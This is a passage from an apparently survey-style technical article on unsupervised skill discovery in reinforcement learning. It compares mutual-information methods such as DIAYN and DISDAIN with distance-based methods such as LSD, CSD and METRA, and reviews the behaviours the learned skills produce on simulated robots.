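| UPSIDE without the tree, 50 skills | 51 | 57 |
| UPSIDE | 86 | 71 |

DIAYN with ten skills reached fewer squares than random actions did. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the experimenters replayed the learned skills without their random variation, which would have taken them to a few more squares. More surprisingly, EDL with an oracle and 50 skills barely beat random actions in the maze with narrow gaps, although it did much better in the U-shaped one. So in a large maze, learning to reach a distant state can be as hard as discovering that it exists.

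The table also suggests that UPSIDE needs both the random part and the tree. In the maze with narrow gaps, the random part without the tree reached 51 squares, and DIAYN skills in a tree without the random part reached 38.

UPSIDE relies on the environment returning the agent to the same start state, since every branch begins there. It also needs a suitable description of the state. For the simulated robots, Kamienny and colleagues gave the discriminator only the robot's position, so they had already decided that spreading out meant moving across the floor.

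### Paying for disagreement

Another approach is to give the agent extra reward where the discriminator lacks experience. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, call the problem "pessimistic exploration" and distinguish two causes of discriminator uncertainty. The state may be new, in which case more visits will resolve the uncertainty, or several skills may visit it, in which case no amount of data will help and the policy has to change. The standard reward is low in both cases.

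Their method, DISDAIN, tells the two cases apart by training M discriminators with different initial weights. The agent receives a bonus when they disagree:

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}q_i(Z\mid s)\right]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H\big[q_i(Z\mid s)\big]$$

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The table gives both rewards for an agent that is running skill 1 of two skills and has two discriminators:

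| Probabilities that the two discriminators give skill 1 | Skill reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.59 | 0 |

The first line describes a familiar state that both skills visit, and the second describes a new state where the discriminators extrapolate differently. The skill reward is zero in both, but only the new state gets a bonus. In the last line, the discriminators have had enough data to agree, and the bonus has disappeared.

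Strouse and colleagues first tested DISDAIN in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach all but one of the cells. The discriminators received only the agent's final cell as input. Because there were more skills (128) than cells, the agent had to spread through all four rooms to get the highest score. Any failure to spread out therefore had to come from the learning process rather than the objective.

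Without a bonus, agents never learned more than 30 effectively different skills and hardly left the first room. The best possible skill set would have scored about 1.2 nats more. With the DISDAIN bonus, the number of skills roughly tripled, and the best runs reached about 90. Using several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, so the improvement came mainly from the bonus. A simple bonus for cells where few episodes had ended worked about as well, so any novelty bonus seems to be enough in a small grid.

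On 57 Atari games, where the agent saw images and had 64 skills, the kind of bonus did matter. DISDAIN increased both the number of skills learned and the range of states visited during training. Random network distillation, a common novelty bonus, trains a network to copy the output of a second, fixed random network and rewards the agent for states where the copy is poor. It did not significantly increase the number of skills learned, and it harmed skill learning when it was about as large as the skill reward. Strouse and colleagues suggest that it suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the reward for skills changes throughout training.

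DISDAIN's pressure to spread comes entirely from the disagreement term and is temporary. Strouse and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the finished skills then maximise the original objective. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) treats the bonus as a resource that gets used up, since the first skill to reach a new area collects it and leaves little for later skills. Once the bonus is gone, only competition between skills can keep them far apart. Competition was intense in the four rooms because there were more skills than cells, whereas an Atari game has far more states than 64 skills can fill.

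### Skills that give up what they found

Agents sometimes get through a narrow gap and later stop using it. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery via Recurrent Skill Training* (Jiang, Gao and Chen, 2022) reports this for DIAYN in a maze with two rooms. During training, two skills passed through the gap and explored the right-hand room, but the finished skills all stayed in the left-hand room.

Their explanation uses a grid of four cells, numbered 0 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. Early in training, one skill moves from cell 0 through cell 2 to cell 3, and a second skill moves from cell 0 through cell 1 to cell 3. Because both visit cell 3, an accurate discriminator gives each a probability of one half there, and the reward is zero. Only one skill visits each of cells 1 and 2, so the discriminator can identify the skill there, and the reward is 0.69 nats. When both skills train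 at the same time, one settles in cell 2 and the other in cell 1, and both stop visiting cell 3.

If only one skill had left, cell 3 would have identified the other and paid it the full 0.69. Jiang and colleagues therefore train the skills one after another, in repeated rounds, so that each can respond to what the others now do. They also replace the discriminator's reward. Every skill j has its own pair of random-distillation networks, and the copying error $e_j(s)$ is high in states that skill j has rarely visited. The reward for skill i is

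$$r_i(s)=-\ln\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(-\alpha\,e_j(s)\big)\right]$$

where α is a constant that sets the scale. If there are ten skills and αe is 5 for all nine others, the reward is 5. If one of the nine already knows the state well, so that its error is zero, the reward drops to 2.1.

In this method, the new reward pushes skills to spread out and reverses Campos and colleagues' comparison. A state that no skill has visited now gets the highest reward, whereas with a discriminator that guesses uniformly it would get none. The reward also does not fade as skill i visits the state more, because it depends only on where the other skills have been. In the four-cell grid, one skill settles in cell 2 and the other keeps its route through cell 1 to cell 3, so together they cover the grid.

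Jiang and colleagues trained ten skills in each of four mazes. Their method covered far more of the mazes than DIAYN and DADS did, but the mutual information between skills and states was about the same for all three. This is to be expected, because mutual information does not distinguish between near and far states. Giving each DIAYN and DADS skill its own network, as in their method, made little difference, so separate networks do not explain the wider coverage.

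The method is slow because only one skill learns at a time and each reward requires a calculation for every other skill. It also needs a list of separate skills and cannot yet use a continuous z.

### Rewarding entropy directly

APS and CIC avoid the problem by adding an explicit state-entropy term. Both start from the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), and estimate its two parts separately. For H(S) they use APT's nearest-neighbour reward, which is high in a new state even if nothing can yet recognise the skill, so the pressure to spread comes from this term.

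APS and CIC differ in how they connect states with skills. APS represents the skill as a vector and rewards the agent when the encoded state points in the same direction. This lets APS use successor features to quickly find the vector that suits a new task. CIC uses contrastive training on pairs of consecutive states, so that a skill matches the pair it produced more closely than it matches other pairs in the same batch.

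The entropy term doesn't depend on which skill is running. On its own, it would send every skill to the same rare region, so the skill-matching part has to keep the skills apart. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* also points out that such exploration rewards can be inefficient in large state spaces.

LEADS, a 2024 method from Le Tolguenec and colleagues, gives each skill a new target state in every round, chosen from the states that skill has recently visited. It favors states that the skill now reaches often, but that earlier versions of all the skills seldom reached and the other current skills seldom visit. Training then makes the skill more likely to reach its target. The comparison with earlier versions pushes the skills toward less visited states, and the comparison with other current skills keeps them different from one another. Because the targets come from the skill's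 own recent experience, each round expands outward from states it can already reach. Le Tolguenec and colleagues acknowledge that, with targets chosen this way, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information.

### Choosing which skill to practise

These methods all change the agent's reward or where it starts. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) keeps the reward the same and changes how often each skill trains. After a skill runs, the program measures how much the discriminator's error, averaged over all skills, has fallen. It then runs the skills that bring the most improvement more often.

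Choosing skills by how much the discriminator is learning from them could shorten the period in which a new state earns little reward. A discriminator has the most to learn from unfamiliar states, so training would return to the skill that visits them. But the method does not favour distant states. A small change of posture that makes two skills easier to tell apart also counts as progress.

Lintunen and colleagues tested whether the skills became distinguishable but did not measure coverage. With 20 skills in three environments, their method did not narrow its choice to a few skills the way a learned prior had. On a simulated running robot, the skills were easier to tell apart after 100 rounds of training than DIAYN's, although DIAYN's also became distinguishable eventually.

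Training the discriminator faster does not remove the underlying problem, because it can at most raise the reward in a new state to the level the agent already gets in a familiar one.

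## Rewarding distance between skills

The reward must depend on distance for a skill to earn more in a distant state than in a nearby one. LSD, CSD and METRA, three methods from 2022 and 2023, achieve this with the same reward formula but measure distance differently.

### LSD and the limit on stretching

LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery) starts from VIC's objective with a continuous z. A network φ maps each state to a point in a latent space, which has as many dimensions as z. The discriminator's guess at z is the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) from the start state to the final state. In their 2022 paper, Park and colleagues split the reward for an accurate guess into two parts and a constant:

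$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z-(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\rVert^{2}=(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^{\top}z-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert^{2}+\text{const}$$

The inner product with z is high when the displacement is long and points in the direction of z, while the squared term penalises long displacements. Suppose z is +1 or −1 in the nine-cell corridor. Ignoring the constant, the reward peaks at 0.5 when the displacement equals z. If the skills end in cells 4 and 6, φ can be the position. If they end in cells 1 and 9, φ can be the position divided by four. Both pairs earn 0.5, so the reward doesn't depend on how far apart the skills end.

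LSD keeps only the inner product. The network could then raise the reward without limit by multiplying all its outputs by a large number, so LSD adds a constraint for every pair of states x and y:

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert$$

A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. It never stretches a distance, so the latent displacement can grow only if the agent's state changes by at least as much. If a robot moves one joint by 0.01 radians, φ can change by at most 0.01, so the network can no longer turn that movement into the full reward by multiplying the angle by 100.

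The values of z also have to average zero. N separate skills are usually coded as lists with a 1 in the skill's own place and zeros elsewhere. With this coding, an agent that found one distant state could go there under every skill and still earn a positive reward. LSD replaces the zeros with −1/(N−1), so the average reward for a shared destination is zero. For the same reason, random changes that are independent of z, such as walls changing colour, add nothing to the reward on average.

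### CSD and changes that are hard to achieve

Straight-line distance treats all state variables alike. A robot arm next to a block can change its state a great deal just by waving, so LSD gives it little reason to touch the block. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replace this distance with one that is large for changes the current skills rarely produce. Their method, CSD, trains a model on the agent's recent experience to predict the next state as a bell curve with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s). The distance measures how far the actual next state is from the prediction:

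$$d(s,s')=(s'-\mu(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s))$$

Suppose the gripper typically ends up 5 cm from its predicted position, and the block ends up 0.1 cm from its predicted position. A 5 cm deviation of the gripper then counts as (5/5)² = 1, while a 1 cm push of the block counts as (1/0.1)² = 100. Once the agent pushes the block so often that a 1 cm deviation is typical, the same push counts as only 1, and some other change brings a larger reward.

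Park and colleagues observed this shift in a simulated kitchen. After about 4,000 episodes, the distance for moving a sliding cabinet door was large. It shrank as the agent learned to move the door, and training moved on to lifting the kettle and opening the microwave. With 16 skills, CSD completed 10 of the kitchen's 13 tasks on average, compared with four for DIAYN, two for LSD and none for DADS. These counts are generous because a task counted as completed if the agent succeeded at least once in 50 runs with random skills.

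Only CSD learned to move the object in all three robot arm tests. Rescaling each variable by its typical variation did not enable LSD to do the same, so putting the variables on a common scale does not fully explain CSD's advantage.

CSD's formula is not a proper distance, because its value from one state to another can differ from its value in reverse, and a direct jump can count for more than a series of small steps. Park and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because the constraint on φ has the same effect as one based on a valid distance that never exceeds d. They acknowledge that CSD may miss slow movements, since it favours large changes, and they did not test it on images. CSD also gives a rare change a high reward even if no task would need it.

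### Deriving METRA

When states are camera images, the straight-line distance between them is a poor measure of how far the agent has moved, because a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room. METRA, which Park and colleagues introduced later in 2023, uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Two places on either side of a wall may be one metre apart in a straight line but forty steps apart for an agent that has to walk around the wall. Their temporal distance is forty whether the state is a position or an image.

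Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p(s,z), the joint distribution of states and skills, and p(s)p(z), the distribution they would have if they were unrelated. METRA uses the Wasserstein distance W between the same two distributions, which gives the Wasserstein dependency measure:

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z)=W\big(p(s,z),\,p(s)p(z)\big)$$

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For example, if two equally likely corridor skills end in cells 4 and 6, only two combinations of cell and skill occur, each with probability 1/2. If cell and skill were unrelated, all four combinations would have probability 1/4. Turning one distribution into the other without changing the skills means moving half the probability two steps, an average distance of 1. If the skills end in cells 1 and 9 instead,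 half the probability moves eight steps, an average distance of 4.

Finding the cheapest way to move probability is impractical in a large environment. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality turns the problem into a search for a score function f:

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z)=\sup_{f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated}}[f]\Big)$$

The first average is over p(s,z) and the second over p(s)p(z). The symbol sup stands for the highest value over all functions that are 1-Lipschitz under the chosen distance. A good f gives high scores to states and skills that occurred together and low scores to random pairings. An agent could train on this formula directly, but it would have to score every state against many extra skills. Park and colleagues therefore simplify it in three ways:

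1. They write the score as φ(s)ᵀψ(z), with a separate 1-Lipschitz limit on each network. With unlimited dimensions, such a product can represent any score function, although the two separate limits are not exactly equivalent to the original one.
2. They count only the final state, as VIC does. The start state does not depend on z, so they can subtract φ(s_0) and write the displacement as a telescoping sum, in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

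$$\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)$$

3. They set ψ(z) = z and give z a mean of zero, which makes the score for random pairings vanish.

What remains is METRA's objective:

$$\sup_{\pi,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert\le 1\ \text{for adjacent states}$$

Adjacent states are one step apart, so the objective only needs to limit the latent distance between them to one unit. A path of k steps then covers at most k units, which means that the latent distance between any two states never exceeds their temporal distance. LSD and CSD have the same objective but use distances other than temporal distance. The derivation also produces the zero-mean codes that LSD used to stop skills from sharing a destination.

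### The training loop

METRA repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill z at the start of each episode, run the policy with it, and store the experience.
2. Train φ to increase (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²) on stored transitions. The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the constraint, and ε is a small cap.
3. Raise λ if steps in the latent space are too long on average, and lower it otherwise.
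4. Train the policy with soft actor-critic on the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

Steps 2 and 4 increase the same quantity, much as DIAYN's discriminator and policy updates do. The methods differ in how the reward changes after a skill that used to stop in cell 6 first walks on to cell 7. Neither DIAYN's discriminator nor METRA's φ has been trained on cell 7, so the reward there is unreliable at first. Training the discriminator on cell 7 only restores the reward to its earlier level. Training φ on it can place cell 7 one unit further out than cell 6, so the agent earns one more unit of reward for going there. METRA still relies on the agent's random moves to reach cell 7 in the first place.

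### What the corridor skills earn

In the corridor, φ can be the number of the cell. With z equal to +1 for one skill and −1 for the other, the objective gives the same 1 and 4 as moving probability did:

| Two equally likely skills | I(S;Z), final cell | Average METRA reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both move at random | 0 | 0 |
| Stop in cells 4 and 6 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Stop in cells 3 and 7 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Stop in cells 5 and 9 | 0.69 | 2 |
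| Stop in cells 1 and 9 | 0.69 | 4 |

All four pairs with separate destinations have the same mutual information, but METRA's reward is four times as large for the pair that reaches the ends as for the pair that stops one cell out.

The agent can also use the network φ to reach goals without further training. To get from state s to goal g, it chooses the z that points from φ(s) to φ(g). In the corridor, z is +1 if the goal is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. This works only if the policy follows z from any state the agent is in, and METRA's robot failed to follow z when the experimenters moved its starting point.

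### How much an agent can earn

If z has length 1, a step earns at most 1, so an episode of T steps earns at most T. The total also cannot exceed the temporal distance between the start and final states. A corridor agent with a hundred moves could still earn only 4, because the ends are four steps from the start. Walking back and forth does not help, since each step back subtracts what the step out earned. The objective therefore rewards spreading out only until the skills reach the furthest states they can within an episode.

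This limit makes the choice of state variables matter less than it does for state entropy. Suppose a robot needs 10 steps to swing a joint through its full range and 200 steps to cross the floor. Swinging the joint can earn at most 10, while walking can earn up to 200, so METRA favours walking and the designer need not single out floor position. Park and colleagues compare φ to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most. METRA's φ uses its few dimensions for the directions in which the shortest paths are longest. Park and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis on temporal distances.

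The number of dimensions of z sets another limit. Suppose a maze has four arms, each four steps long, that meet at the start. If z has only one dimension, the latent space is a line, and φ can place two arms on each side of the start. A skill pair that uses one arm on each side earns the maximum of 4, so the agent gets no more reward for using the other two. With two dimensions, each arm can have its own direction. Park and colleagues used two dimensions for Ant and for a simulated humanoid, and four for a quadruped controlled from camera images.

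### Movements that earn too little

METRA gives an agent too little reward for getting to places that are hard to reach but easy to leave. The temporal distance between two states can depend on direction, but their latent distance is the same both ways, so it can't exceed the shorter of the two temporal distances. If a robot needs 20 steps to climb onto a ledge and one step to fall off, the total reward for the climb is at most 1.

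Suppose the corridor has a one-way chute that leads from cell 9 back to the start, cell 5, in a single step. Cell 9 can then be at most one unit from the start, and cell 8 at most two. The rightward skill can earn at most 2, which it already gets at cell 7, so it gains nothing by continuing to the end.

Park and colleagues suggest replacing the latent distance with a quasimetric, a distance that can depend on direction. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) describes several quasimetrics that a network can learn. They still obey the triangle inequality, so a detour never counts as shorter than the direct route.

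Another drawback of setting ψ(z) = z is that the objective then rewards only movement in a straight line through the latent space. With a one-dimensional z in the corridor, every skill with a positive z gets the most reward by walking to cell 9, even if z can be any number. No skill stops in cell 7, whereas maximizing mutual information with nine skills would produce one that does. The skills still pass through every cell, so coverage does not decrease.

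For the same reason, METRA gives agents no incentive to move slowly. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) uses a norm-matching reward, which also controls how fast the robot performs a skill. Because the original reward is often more stable early in training, the method starts with it and gradually switches to norm matching.

Repetitive movements can earn no reward. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tried METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 controllable joint dimensions. The state described the body relative to itself, without its position in the room. After one full stride, the humanoid is back in nearly the same pose, so φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) is about zero, and so is the reward. Adding position or elapsed time to the state did not solve the problem, because the new variable dominated the latent space and the policy neglected the rest of the state.

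METRA's reward for walking depends on whether the state reveals the agent's location. Park and colleagues used coloured floors in their image-based walking tests so that the agent could infer its location.

Rho and colleagues went back to DIAYN's reward. They first trained an encoder on 20 recorded human motions so that each motion had its own direction in the latent space. The agent then learned to reproduce the motions and to find variations on them, such as sidestepping in several directions from one recording of a sidestep to the right. Without recordings, neither DIAYN nor METRA produced meaningful movements on this body. The recordings had already determined which movements were worth learning, so the result is not evidence that mutual information explores better than distance.

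### The dispute over mutual information

METRA achieved better coverage than earlier methods in most of its tests, including a comparison with 11 of them. In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success, although that success had seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong objective.

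They begin with the way METRA trains φ. Contrastive learning trains a network to match things that belong together and to separate random pairings. Let u = φ(s′) − φ(s) be the latent displacement in one step, z the skill that was running, and z′ a random skill. A contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions is

$$I(S,S';Z)\ge\mathbb{E}\big[u^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{\,u^{\top}z'}\Big]$$

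METRA also maximises the inner product uᵀz. For short steps, the logarithmic term is roughly ‖u‖²/(2D), where D is the number of dimensions of z, so it penalises longer steps much as METRA's λ‖u‖² does. With two dimensions and a step of length 1, the logarithmic term is 0.24 and the approximation gives 0.25. The two penalties approximately match only when λ is close to 1/(2D), but METRA keeps adjusting λ during training.

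Zheng and colleagues also question whether METRA enforces its own constraint. Limiting every pair of adjacent states would require a separate λ for each pair, but in practice METRA uses one λ for all pairs. They conclude that METRA limits only the average squared length of a step. After 20 million steps of training on Ant, they sampled 10,000 transitions and found an average squared length of 0.9884, with individual values spread around it.

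Under an average limit, short steps can compensate for long ones. If both corridor skills take one step out and then stand still for three moves, φ could stretch that one step to length 2, because the mean squared step length would be (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. These skills would then earn 2 instead of 1, while skills that walk to the ends would still earn 4, so the objective would still favour distance, but less strongly.

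Zheng and colleagues leave the cap ε in METRA's training loop out of their analysis because it is only 0.001, but a smaller cap makes the constraint stricter. Each short step can offset at most 0.001 of another step's excess, so three steps of zero length would let a fourth reach a length of only about 1.0015. METRA therefore probably stays closer to its stated constraint than their analysis implies, although a single λ cannot enforce the constraint exactly for every pair.

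### The term that METRA leaves out

The second part of their argument concerns the policy. DIAYN and similar methods train the discriminator and the policy on the same bound. METRA's policy reward contains only the inner product uᵀz and omits the logarithmic term. It is therefore equal to the mutual information bound plus that term, which grows with the length of the step. The table shows the size of each part in the corridor for a step in the direction of z, with z equal to +1 or −1:

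| Length of the latent step | METRA reward | Logarithmic term | Mutual information bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

The bound levels off at ln 2 = 0.69, because once a step identifies the skill, a longer step cannot identify it any better, whereas METRA's reward keeps growing with step length. Zheng and colleagues call the logarithmic term "anti-exploration" when it is part of the reward. They interpret its removal as an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps only the information in a transition that relates to z.

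This analysis led to a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). CSF keeps METRA's policy reward but trains φ on the contrastive bound, so it needs no λ. In practice, CSF multiplies the logarithmic term by 5 when training φ, which leaves a valid but looser lower bound. CSF also learns successor features, which here predict the total future change in φ after each action. The policy then chooses actions whose predicted change points in the direction of z.

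Zheng and colleagues tested CSF on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, another robot environment, with ten runs of each. CSF did about as well as METRA overall, better on some tasks and worse on others. On the humanoid, both covered a similar range of positions, but METRA was slightly better at reaching goals without further training. The two also performed similarly when a controller chose among the learned skills to steer the humanoid to a goal or to get a simulated runner over hurdles.

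Three further tests on Ant, all measured by the positions it covered, show which parts matter:

- METRA performed just as well when they replaced its training objective for φ with the contrastive one.
- CSF failed to discover skills when they put the logarithmic term back into the policy reward.
- CSF also failed when they replaced the inner product uᵀz with other ways of scoring a transition against a skill, including a general network that received both states.

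### Where the pressure to spread comes from

The first of these tests is good evidence that METRA does not need the Wasserstein distance to cover a wide area, at least on Ant. The other two show that mutual information alone was not enough. With the logarithmic term restored, the policy maximised a valid lower bound on mutual information and still failed. This fits the mathematical result that exact mutual information does not depend on distance, and nothing in CSF contradicts that result.

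The inner product also rewards movement, as DADS does when its model predicts changes in position. Skills earn nothing while standing still in different cells, because φ(s′) − φ(s) is zero. The general network in the third test could have learned to recognise a skill from its location alone, which may be why it did so badly.

CSF probably still relies on temporal distance too, although it doesn't use an explicit distance. Its contrastive objective compares consecutive states and penalises long latent steps, so a large total displacement takes many steps, and the reward grows as the agent keeps moving in one direction. The claim that mutual information cannot drive coverage is therefore too broad if it includes methods that learn φ from a mutual information bound, but it holds up well for methods that also use mutual information as the whole reward.

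Later authors classify the methods differently. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* describes Zheng and colleagues' work as connecting METRA to contrastive learning. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) group METRA and CSF as "metric-aware" methods. Although Rho and colleagues build on DIAYN, they repeat the original diagnosis that tiny differences can satisfy a mutual information objective.

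Yang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the Wasserstein distance that does not depend on METRA. They propose an objective, WSEP, that measures the separation between skills by Wasserstein distance instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence. They show that an agent maximizing WSEP can discover more of the policies that are optimal for some task than an agent maximizing mutual information can.

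Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how well CSF would cope with environments that have many objects, hidden information or random outcomes. METRA had not been tested on games such as Atari either. The evidence in the dispute therefore comes mainly from simulated robots, for which moving far is an unusually good stand-in for exploring.

### Distance methods since 2025

Most newer distance methods keep METRA's reward and change other parts of the method. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) makes the distance interchangeable, so the same training loop can run with any of several definitions. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds symmetry into the representation of skills while keeping the Wasserstein objective. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) gives the latent space a fixed boundary and trains a second policy to propose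 skills with high regret, so the agent practices skills that can still improve.

GenDa (Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem caused by reusing old experience. METRA stores each trajectory with the skill z that the policy was following. As φ and the policy change, the same z comes to produce a different movement, so the stored label becomes misleading. If the agent once moved left under z = +1 and now moves right, the old trajectories train φ in the wrong direction.

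GenDa relabels each stored trajectory with the direction in which it moves according to the current φ:

$$z_{\text{relabelled}}=\frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert}$$

GenDa relabels trajectories so that each one matches its own label by construction, which means the new labels could all end up pointing the same way. With METRA's fixed prior, the label entropy H(Z), one of the two entropies that make up mutual information, is constant. Relabelling removes that guarantee, so GenDa keeps METRA's distance objective and adds a contrastive term that raises H(Z) by pushing the labels apart.

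## What the learned skill sets look like

Most published skill sets were learned with a few simulated bodies. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves only forwards and backwards, the hopper is a single leg, and the ant can walk anywhere on a flat floor. Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on all three.

### Runners, hoppers and ants

The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. The ant learned to jump, to turn on the spot, to flip onto its back and to walk along many different curves, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

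In two simpler tests, several skills solved the same task in different ways. When the task was to keep a pendulum balanced upright, some skills held it still at different points along the track, while others swayed back and forth by different amounts and at different speeds. In the other task, a weak car has to build up speed before it can climb a hill. Most of the successful skills reversed first, but a few drove forwards, then back, then forwards again.

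Eysenbach and colleagues also scored each skill with the standard reward for moving forwards, which the skills had not received in training. Some hopper skills hopped or stood for the whole episode and earned at least 1,000. Others lunged forwards or dived backwards and earned between 100 and 1,000, and the rest fell over at once and earned less than 100. Algorithms that train directly on this reward usually reach 1,000 to 3,000. An ant that does nothing earns about 1,000 because its reward includes a bonus for surviving. No learned ant skill earned more than that, because moving incurs a penalty for effort and the ant skills' curved paths brought too little forward progress to offset it.

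The curves probably result from how DIAYN identifies skills. Its discriminator predicts the skill from single states, so a steady turn can identify a skill as well as a steady heading can, and the reward doesn't favour straight paths. But a curve limits how far Ant gets. On a circle with a radius of two metres, it is never more than four metres from its start.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared DIAYN's skills with VIME, a pure exploration method that trains a single policy, using rewards for running, jumping and moving away from the start. For each reward, some skills did well, while VIME did badly on all three. The comparison somewhat favours DIAYN, because it needs only one good skill per reward, whereas VIME's single policy has to do well on all of them.

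### Poses instead of steps

Later experiments with the same kind of objective produced much less movement. In their LSD paper, Park and colleagues trained DIAYN on Ant with a continuous z, and the robot took up different postures without travelling. DADS and APS gave similar results, and increasing z from two dimensions to five did not help. The exception among the earlier methods was IBOL, which first trains a low-level controller that makes distant states easier to reach.

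Park and colleagues also put all the state variables on a common scale and measured how far each robot's final state was from its initial state. Half-cheetah and Ant robots trained with DIAYN or DADS ended closer to their initial state than robots acting at random, so training had made them move less. Park and colleagues explain that z is easier to recover from the state when the robot is predictable and static.

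*Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features* (Smith, Luketina and colleagues) describes ants trained with DIAYN that change their joint positions and orientation without moving consistently across the floor. The paper points out that an action changes a joint angle directly, while changing location takes a long series of coordinated actions. If joint angle and location identify the skill equally well, the agent will learn to vary the joint angle first.

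These poses are not easy to reconcile with the running and flipping in the original DIAYN experiments. Eysenbach and colleagues used a list of separate skills and described Ant's state with 111 numbers, while Park and colleagues used a continuous z and a different state description. Training length may matter too. Park and colleagues trained for up to 400 million steps (two million episodes of up to 200 steps each), while the training curves in the DIAYN paper stop at about one million. On a hurdle course, half-cheetahs with DIAYN or DADS skills did worse after two million episodes of skill training than after 500,000, which Park and colleagues attribute to a drift towards posing. Running may therefore be an early stage that disappears with long training, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

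LSD, which rewards distance in the state space, produced ants that walked far from the start in almost every direction. With 16 separate skills instead of a continuous z, the same method learned a more varied set:

| Behaviour in LSD's 16-skill set for Ant | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| Walking or running | 5 |
| Rotating | 6 |
| Holding a pose | 3 |
| Flipping over | 2 |

A half-cheetah with separate skills ran in several postures, rolled in both directions and held different poses. A simulated humanoid moved in various directions at various speeds, with a different gait for each skill.

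The coding of z explains much of the difference. With discrete skills, each skill has its own dimension in the latent space, and its reward subtracts movement along the other skills' dimensions. Skills that run in the same direction therefore lose reward, and some do better by changing the robot's orientation instead. The continuous version doesn't subtract this movement. When Park and colleagues gave it three to five dimensions, it still mostly learned to walk, and several skills walked in the same direction.

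The continuous version also ignores Ant's leg joints almost completely, because every stride returns them to nearly the same angles.

### METRA against eleven other methods

The broadest comparison of behaviours is in the METRA paper, where Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods in five environments:

| Environment | Agent's input | Form of z for METRA | Steps per episode | Unit of coverage |
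|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 18 numbers | 16 separate skills | 200 | 1-unit stretch of the line |
| Ant | 29 numbers | 2 dimensions | 200 | 1×1 square of floor |
| Quadruped | Camera image | 4 dimensions | 400 | 1×1 square of floor |
| Humanoid | Camera image | 2 dimensions | 400 | 1×1 square of floor |
| Kitchen with a robot arm | Camera image | 24 separate skills | 50 | One of six tasks, such as opening the microwave |

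Four of the 11 methods learn skills: DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD. Six others mainly explore: APT, APS, random network distillation, and three that reward the agent for uncertainty about what will happen next. The last, LEXA, learns to reach goals, so Park and colleagues compared it with METRA on goal-reaching rather than coverage. They ran the coverage tests with eight random seeds.

For the skill methods, coverage is the number of squares or tasks that 48 randomly drawn skills reached together, with each skill run once without random variation in its actions. METRA had the best coverage in most environments and was the only method that learned to walk in the two camera-based walking environments. LSD also learned to walk when the agent received numbers instead of images, but DIAYN, DADS and CIC left large parts of the space unexplored even then.

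The goal distances in a later test by Park and colleagues give a rough idea of scale. For the half-cheetah, goals were up to 100 units from the origin in either direction. The limit along each axis was 50 units for Ant, 15 for the quadruped and 10 for the humanoid. METRA's success with the humanoid therefore concerns a much smaller area than its success with Ant.

METRA learned similar behaviours across seeds, and its skills generally became more diverse as the number of discrete skills or dimensions of z increased. As with LSD, discrete skills produced behaviours besides walking, including backflips and static postures. A two-dimensional z corresponded closely to the robot's position on the floor, both for Ant and for the humanoid that received images.

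### Why exploration methods covered little ground

The exploration methods mostly produced chaotic, random-looking movement, and they did not fully explore the available space even on the half-cheetah and Ant. Park and colleagues attribute this to the endless supply of new joint positions described earlier.

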